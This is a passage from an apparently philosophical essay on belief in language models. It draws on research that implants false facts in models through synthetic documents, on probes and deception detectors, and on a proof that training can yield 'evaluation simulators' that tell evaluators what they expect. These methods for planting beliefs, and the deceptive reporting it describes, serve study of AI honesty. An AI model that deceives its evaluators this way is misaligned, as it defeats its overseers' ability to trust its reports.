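Slocum and colleagues tried three ways of implanting each fact. The first was a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the conversation starts. The second was direct editing, which adjusts a model's weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake. The third was training the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

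They then measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- *Generality*: does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? For the claim about cakes, they asked for smart-oven software, safety advice for bakery kitchens and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
- *Robustness*: does the model stand by the fact under pressure? They told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four rounds.
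- *Internal resemblance*: do the model's activations for the false fact look like its activations for things it really knows?

Direct editing did badly on all three measures. It often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged. The method takes single short sentences as input, though, so the researchers had to split a description of several paragraphs to use it.

System prompts did well on generality, except with egregiously false claims, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. A system prompt could make the model say that the amendment had passed, but when told to answer according to what it actually believed, the model correctly said that it had failed. After training on documents, the model gave the false result even with that instruction.

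Training on documents worked best overall. The model used most of the facts in related tasks, defended them in debate, and gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were all in English. Variety mattered a great deal. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions but applied the fact much less in indirect ones. The Qwen3 models trained on one repeated statement had a similar weakness.

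Extra reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, also trained on such documents, changed its position while reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. Plausibility mattered more, since the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false answers accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in most measures of success.

### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. They then tested it on pairs of statements, one with the implanted falsehood and one with the fact it replaced. An implant succeeded if the probe classified the falsehood as true and the fact as false. Implants made with system prompts and with documents both usually succeeded, except for the most egregious falsehoods.

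This partly answers the worry that such probes detect only what is true, because the probe followed the model's new information after the implant. But the probe might still be detecting what people widely accept. The documents describe a world in which experts agree on the false fact, so training on them could also have changed the model's picture of general opinion.

The prompted models also show that a single probe reading can predict little about what a model will say later. The probe classified their false facts as true, yet the models gave up many of those facts when told to scrutinise them. The probe may have been right about what the models accepted at the time, since they had not yet been given that instruction. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, new text can change what a model goes along with.

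In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed those from documents about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

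Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that detection does not prove disbelief. Their invented documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and one probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. Someone who first read a fact under a shocking headline might also remember it as surprising and still believe it.

### A model with two laws of gravity

The model trained on documents about inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems. The false law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

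Several internal arrangements could produce this behaviour. The model might store both laws and use one or the other depending on how the question is worded. It might store only the correct law but tend to write cubes in physics formulas. Or it might accept the false law for the purpose of solving the problem, as a barrister accepts a client's innocence.

Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against pretence for other facts. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, a model they had told to pretend gave up many subtle and pre-cutoff claims, while models trained on documents kept more of them. The difference appeared only for those two kinds of claim, so we can learn little from it about gravity.

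Experiments inside the model could narrow this down, and an implanted fact has an advantage over an ordinary one here, because researchers know which parameters the implant changed. Slocum and colleagues used a method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a restricted change to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is a table of weights. B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one, and multiplying them gives the change to W, a table of the same size. In the most restricted version, B has one column and A has one row. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, but the change depends on only 2,000. With enough training, changes this restricted could still implant facts reliably.

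Switching off the whole change would restore the original model, removing the false law from both physics problems and planet estimates. That would not show that both depend on one state, because the change can affect many weight matrices, and different matrices might serve different tasks. The tasks would then depend on separate states with a common origin. A better experiment would switch off the change one part at a time. If switching off the same small part affected formulas, planet estimates and answers in Korean, all three would probably have a common cause.

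### Four cases

The table shows what each theorist should say about four cases if such experiments succeeded and we knew both how a model behaves and what produces its behaviour. It leaves out consciousness, although Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include it. The last column is for someone who extends Davies' condition to the several effects of one belief, which Davies did not do.

| Case | Dispositionalist | Armstrong | Fodor | Defender of Davies' condition |
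|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent behaviour from one shared state | It believes | It believes, and the state is the belief | It believes if the state is separate and has the right content | It believes |
| Coherent behaviour from separate states | It believes | Every disposition has a basis, but no single state is the belief | It believes if a state with the right content works as a premise | It does not believe |
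| Shared state, incoherent behaviour | It half believes at most, unless something excuses the failures | It believes if the state would normally produce the behaviour | It may believe, if something is blocking the effects | A common cause is not enough |
| The gravity model | It is an in-between case | Each response has a basis, including the criticism | It depends on which laws the model represents and how it uses them | It depends on whether the uses of the false law share a cause |

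#### Coherent behaviour from one shared state

Researchers might find a few components that a model needs for everything it does with the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Without them, the model could no longer name the capital, pick it from a list or book the right train, but it would still know about Rome. All four theorists can agree that the intact model has the belief, so the discovery would be good evidence for the belief but could not show that Fodor is right and Ryle is wrong. If removing the components also damaged what the model knows about Rome, only Fodor would have a reason to object to attributing the belief to the intact model.

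Some AI systems seem to come close to this arrangement by design. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are programs that plan using a language model and store their memories in text files. In one experiment with such agents in a simulated town called Smallville, an agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Its goals and observations were English sentences that it used to make its plans.

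Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents like these have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories, including Fodor's. On Schwitzgebel's view, agents without conscious experience would be borderline cases. A psychofunctionalist, who defines mental states by their roles in a scientific theory of the human mind, might deny that such agents have beliefs, because they work so differently from people.

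A sentence in a file is easy to find and delete, but an agent of this kind might still lack single-state unity. Its file records observations, later reflections and plans, so it could contain the time of the party in several places. What the agent knows about Paris may be stored in the language model's weights rather than as a sentence in the file.

#### Coherent behaviour from separate states

Elhelo and colleagues found evidence of separate components for separate question formats, which suggests that a real model's dispositions could have separate internal causes, at least in part. Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting 16 answers from one number would not rule this out.

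A dispositionalist has no reason to stop attributing the belief. Armstrong faces the difficulty described earlier, that several states that qualify equally well as the belief can't each be identical with it. Fodor can allow several copies of a representation, but he would need to know that at least one of them combines with the model's other beliefs and its aims. A component that only helps to choose "Paris" in multiple-choice questions may be more like the rat's aversion to a food than a belief.

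Defenders of Davies' condition have the hardest verdict to accept. Suppose an engineer replaces a model's six records of the French capital with one record that serves the same six purposes. The model's answers, its speed and its responses to news about the capital all stay the same. On the extended condition, the model did not believe that Paris was the capital until the engineer merged the records. Most people would surely say that the engineer had simplified how the model stores a belief it already had.

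The defender could reply that a model with one record is less likely to contradict itself after damage or further training. That gives an engineer a good reason to prefer a single record, but it doesn't show that belief requires one. A couple who keep two copies of their marriage certificate are just as married as a couple who keep one, even if keeping the copies consistent takes more work.

#### A shared state with incoherent behaviour

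Suppose that a model has one record of the fact about Paris, and researchers can trace all its correct answers to that record. But the model often says "Lyon", chooses Marseille from a list or books a train to Nice. A dispositionalist would not count this as full belief unless something excused the failures, such as an instruction to deceive.

On Fodor's view, finding the record isn't enough to establish a belief, because the record must also do what beliefs do. On Armstrong's view, a state that is apt to produce the behaviour can be the belief even while something else masks its effects. But if nothing masks them and the state still has few of the right effects, it is probably not a belief on his view. A defender of Davies' condition can say that the correct answers have a common cause, but a common cause of a few correct answers is not enough for a belief.

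Interpretability could help all four theorists here. If researchers switched off the part of the model that follows an instruction to deceive, and the correct answers returned, the instruction had been masking the model's dispositions. If no such change restored the correct answers, the model probably lacked those dispositions. A dispositionalist would care about this result because it shows what the model would do in other conditions.

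#### The gravity model

A dispositionalist can describe the gravity model fully without choosing between "believes" and "does not believe". The model is disposed to use the inverse-cube law in calculations but to reject it when checking for errors. Similarly, Geraldine denies that her son smokes but is afraid when he comes home late.

Armstrong can point to an internal basis for each of these dispositions, but that doesn't make one a better guide to belief than the other. On Fodor's view, the model has contradictory beliefs if it represents both laws and uses each as a premise. If it uses the false law only while playing along with an exercise, it may believe the true one. Davies' condition requires the calculations and planet estimates to share a cause. If they do, the model meets the condition for those uses of the false law, but the condition doesn't determine how much weight to give the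 model's criticism.

So the same experiment could answer Fodor's question without changing the dispositionalist's verdict. But if it found both records, then even on Fodor's view it would be a mistake to ask which law the model "really" believes, because that question assumes there is only one.

### Evidence of belief and part of belief

The table combines two uses of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. An internal finding can be evidence about what a model would do in untested situations, and it can also show whether the model has something that belief requires. To separate these uses, we can ask whether looking inside a model could still change our minds about whether it believes something if we already knew everything it would ever do, including how it would respond to any news.

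A dispositionalist would say that belief doesn't require a single internal cause. Armstrong would want to check that something inside the model, rather than a remote computer, was responsible for its behaviour. Fodor and a defender of Davies' condition would need to know more about the states responsible.

Nobody has such complete knowledge, so internal evidence is useful to everyone. Suppose that 90 per cent of implanted facts with a certain internal signature survive a debate, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Finding the signature before a debate would be a good reason to expect the model to defend the fact. After the debate, we would already know how it went, though the signature may still help us predict other debates. On a dispositional view, the signature can only help with such predictions, while on Fodor's view it could also help to show that the model has the kind of state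 that belief requires.

Slocum and colleagues include internal resemblance in their definition of belief depth, alongside generality and robustness. This makes sense for a practical measure, but it obscures the choice of whether internal resemblance should count when the measures disagree. If a false claim has all the effects of a belief but a probe can still distinguish it from the model's real knowledge, a dispositionalist should say the model fully believes it. Someone who gives the internal measure equal weight will say the model believes it less deeply.

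### What a deception detector needs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a dispositional view of belief, or something close to it. They ask whether researchers could reliably detect a model that tries to mislead people, which requires knowing what the model believes. Following Dennett, they say a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. On this view, an explicit representation is perhaps sufficient for belief but not necessary.

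Even on this view, it can be hard to identify a language model's beliefs. We can usually infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we may be unsure both what it believes and what it wants. If the model only talks, we also have no separate actions to compare with its words.

Context adds to the difficulty. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. But when they gave it more obviously fictional roles and then said it could stop roleplaying, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. They think the first prompt really changed what the model believed about itself. The two cases differ in the model's dispositions, so the difference could be discovered without finding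 a representation.

Smith and colleagues also argue that training a model on invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, would not by itself give researchers a known false belief for testing a lie detector. They say researchers would first have to establish that the model had the belief, using the same methods they would use for any other model. Slocum and colleagues' mixed results support this, since training on documents about inverse-cube gravity did not produce a straightforward belief in it.

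Smith and colleagues do not require beliefs to have a common internal cause, but they point out that a detector may need one. A chess program may favour a tactic, such as the early queen moves in Dennett's example, because of many separate searches through possible positions, with nothing inside it that corresponds to the tactic. If a model's deceptions arose in a similar way, it could have a real pattern of deceiving people and still contain nothing for a probe to find. Failing to find a common cause would therefore be a problem for building a detector, but it would not show that the model was honest or had no beliefs.

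### Representations and actions

A representationalist has a more direct reason to search inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) compare language models with several philosophical theories of representation and conclude that the models have robust internal representations of the world. They thought it was still an open question whether the models also have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires.

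One of interpretability researchers' main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could still identify from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a probe might have computed the position from a record of the moves in those activations, even if the model never represented the board. So researchers also edit the activations. If they change what they think represents a black square, and the model then chooses moves as if that square were white, the model is probably using the representation.

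This kind of evidence bears on Fodor's requirement that mental states both have content and cause behaviour. It doesn't show that a single state causes all of a belief's dispositions, because predicting a legal move is only one use of the information, and the same model might represent the board separately for another task. Goldstein and Levinstein also locate the representations in activations, not in the weights, so this evidence does not directly concern lasting beliefs such as the one about Paris.

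Their caution about action matters even for a representationalist, because watching what the model does is part of how researchers find out whether a map of the board plays the role of a belief.

### Why good answers do not guarantee honest ones

A model might have learned to say something other than what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study whether developers can prevent this by rewarding correct answers. Latent knowledge here means knowledge of facts that the developers cannot observe.

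One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct. A human engineer evaluates its answers. Friedl and colleagues represent what the model believes by a set of probabilities, and call its answer y to a question about Y honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the model observes)

An honest model gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, whereas an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator thinks most likely. Suppose the model assigns a 95 per cent probability to some code containing a subtle error, while the engineer evaluating its answer is 90 per cent sure that the code is fine. An honest model will call the code incorrect, and a simulator will call it correct.

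The argument for impossibility runs roughly as follows:

1. During training, the engineer sees only code that is easy enough to judge correctly.
2. A capable honest model and a simulator can therefore give the same answers and earn the same rewards.
3. If the training method has no preference between models that do equally well, it may produce either one.
4. The two will give different answers when they meet code that fools the engineer.

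So perfect feedback during training does not guarantee an honest model. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then, under certain technical conditions, every model that performs optimally in all circumstances will be a simulator.

The main result depends heavily on the assumption in step 3. Real training methods may favour some solutions over others that earn the same reward, and if they favoured honest models, the theorem would not apply. The theorem also shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. The proofs assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, that the model is never wrong about what it observes, and that it answers with a single best guess. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about variables sets aside a serious problem,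 since an advanced system might understand the world through quite different concepts.

The theorem does not favour any theory of belief, and Friedl and colleagues try to avoid taking sides. Dispositionalists can accept that two models that behave alike in training can differ in honesty, because the models also differ in their dispositions, since only one of them would report the subtle error. A simulator that believes the code is faulty might also refuse to rely on it for a task of its own. It could then have most of the dispositions that go with that belief, except the disposition to say so when the engineer asks.

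Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to give better feedback during training. That could help, but a probe can have the same ambiguity, because "the code is correct" and "an engineer would call it correct" have the same label whenever the engineer judges the code accurately. Implanted falsehoods could help separate the model's view from the engineer's, but only after behavioural tests have shown that the implant worked.
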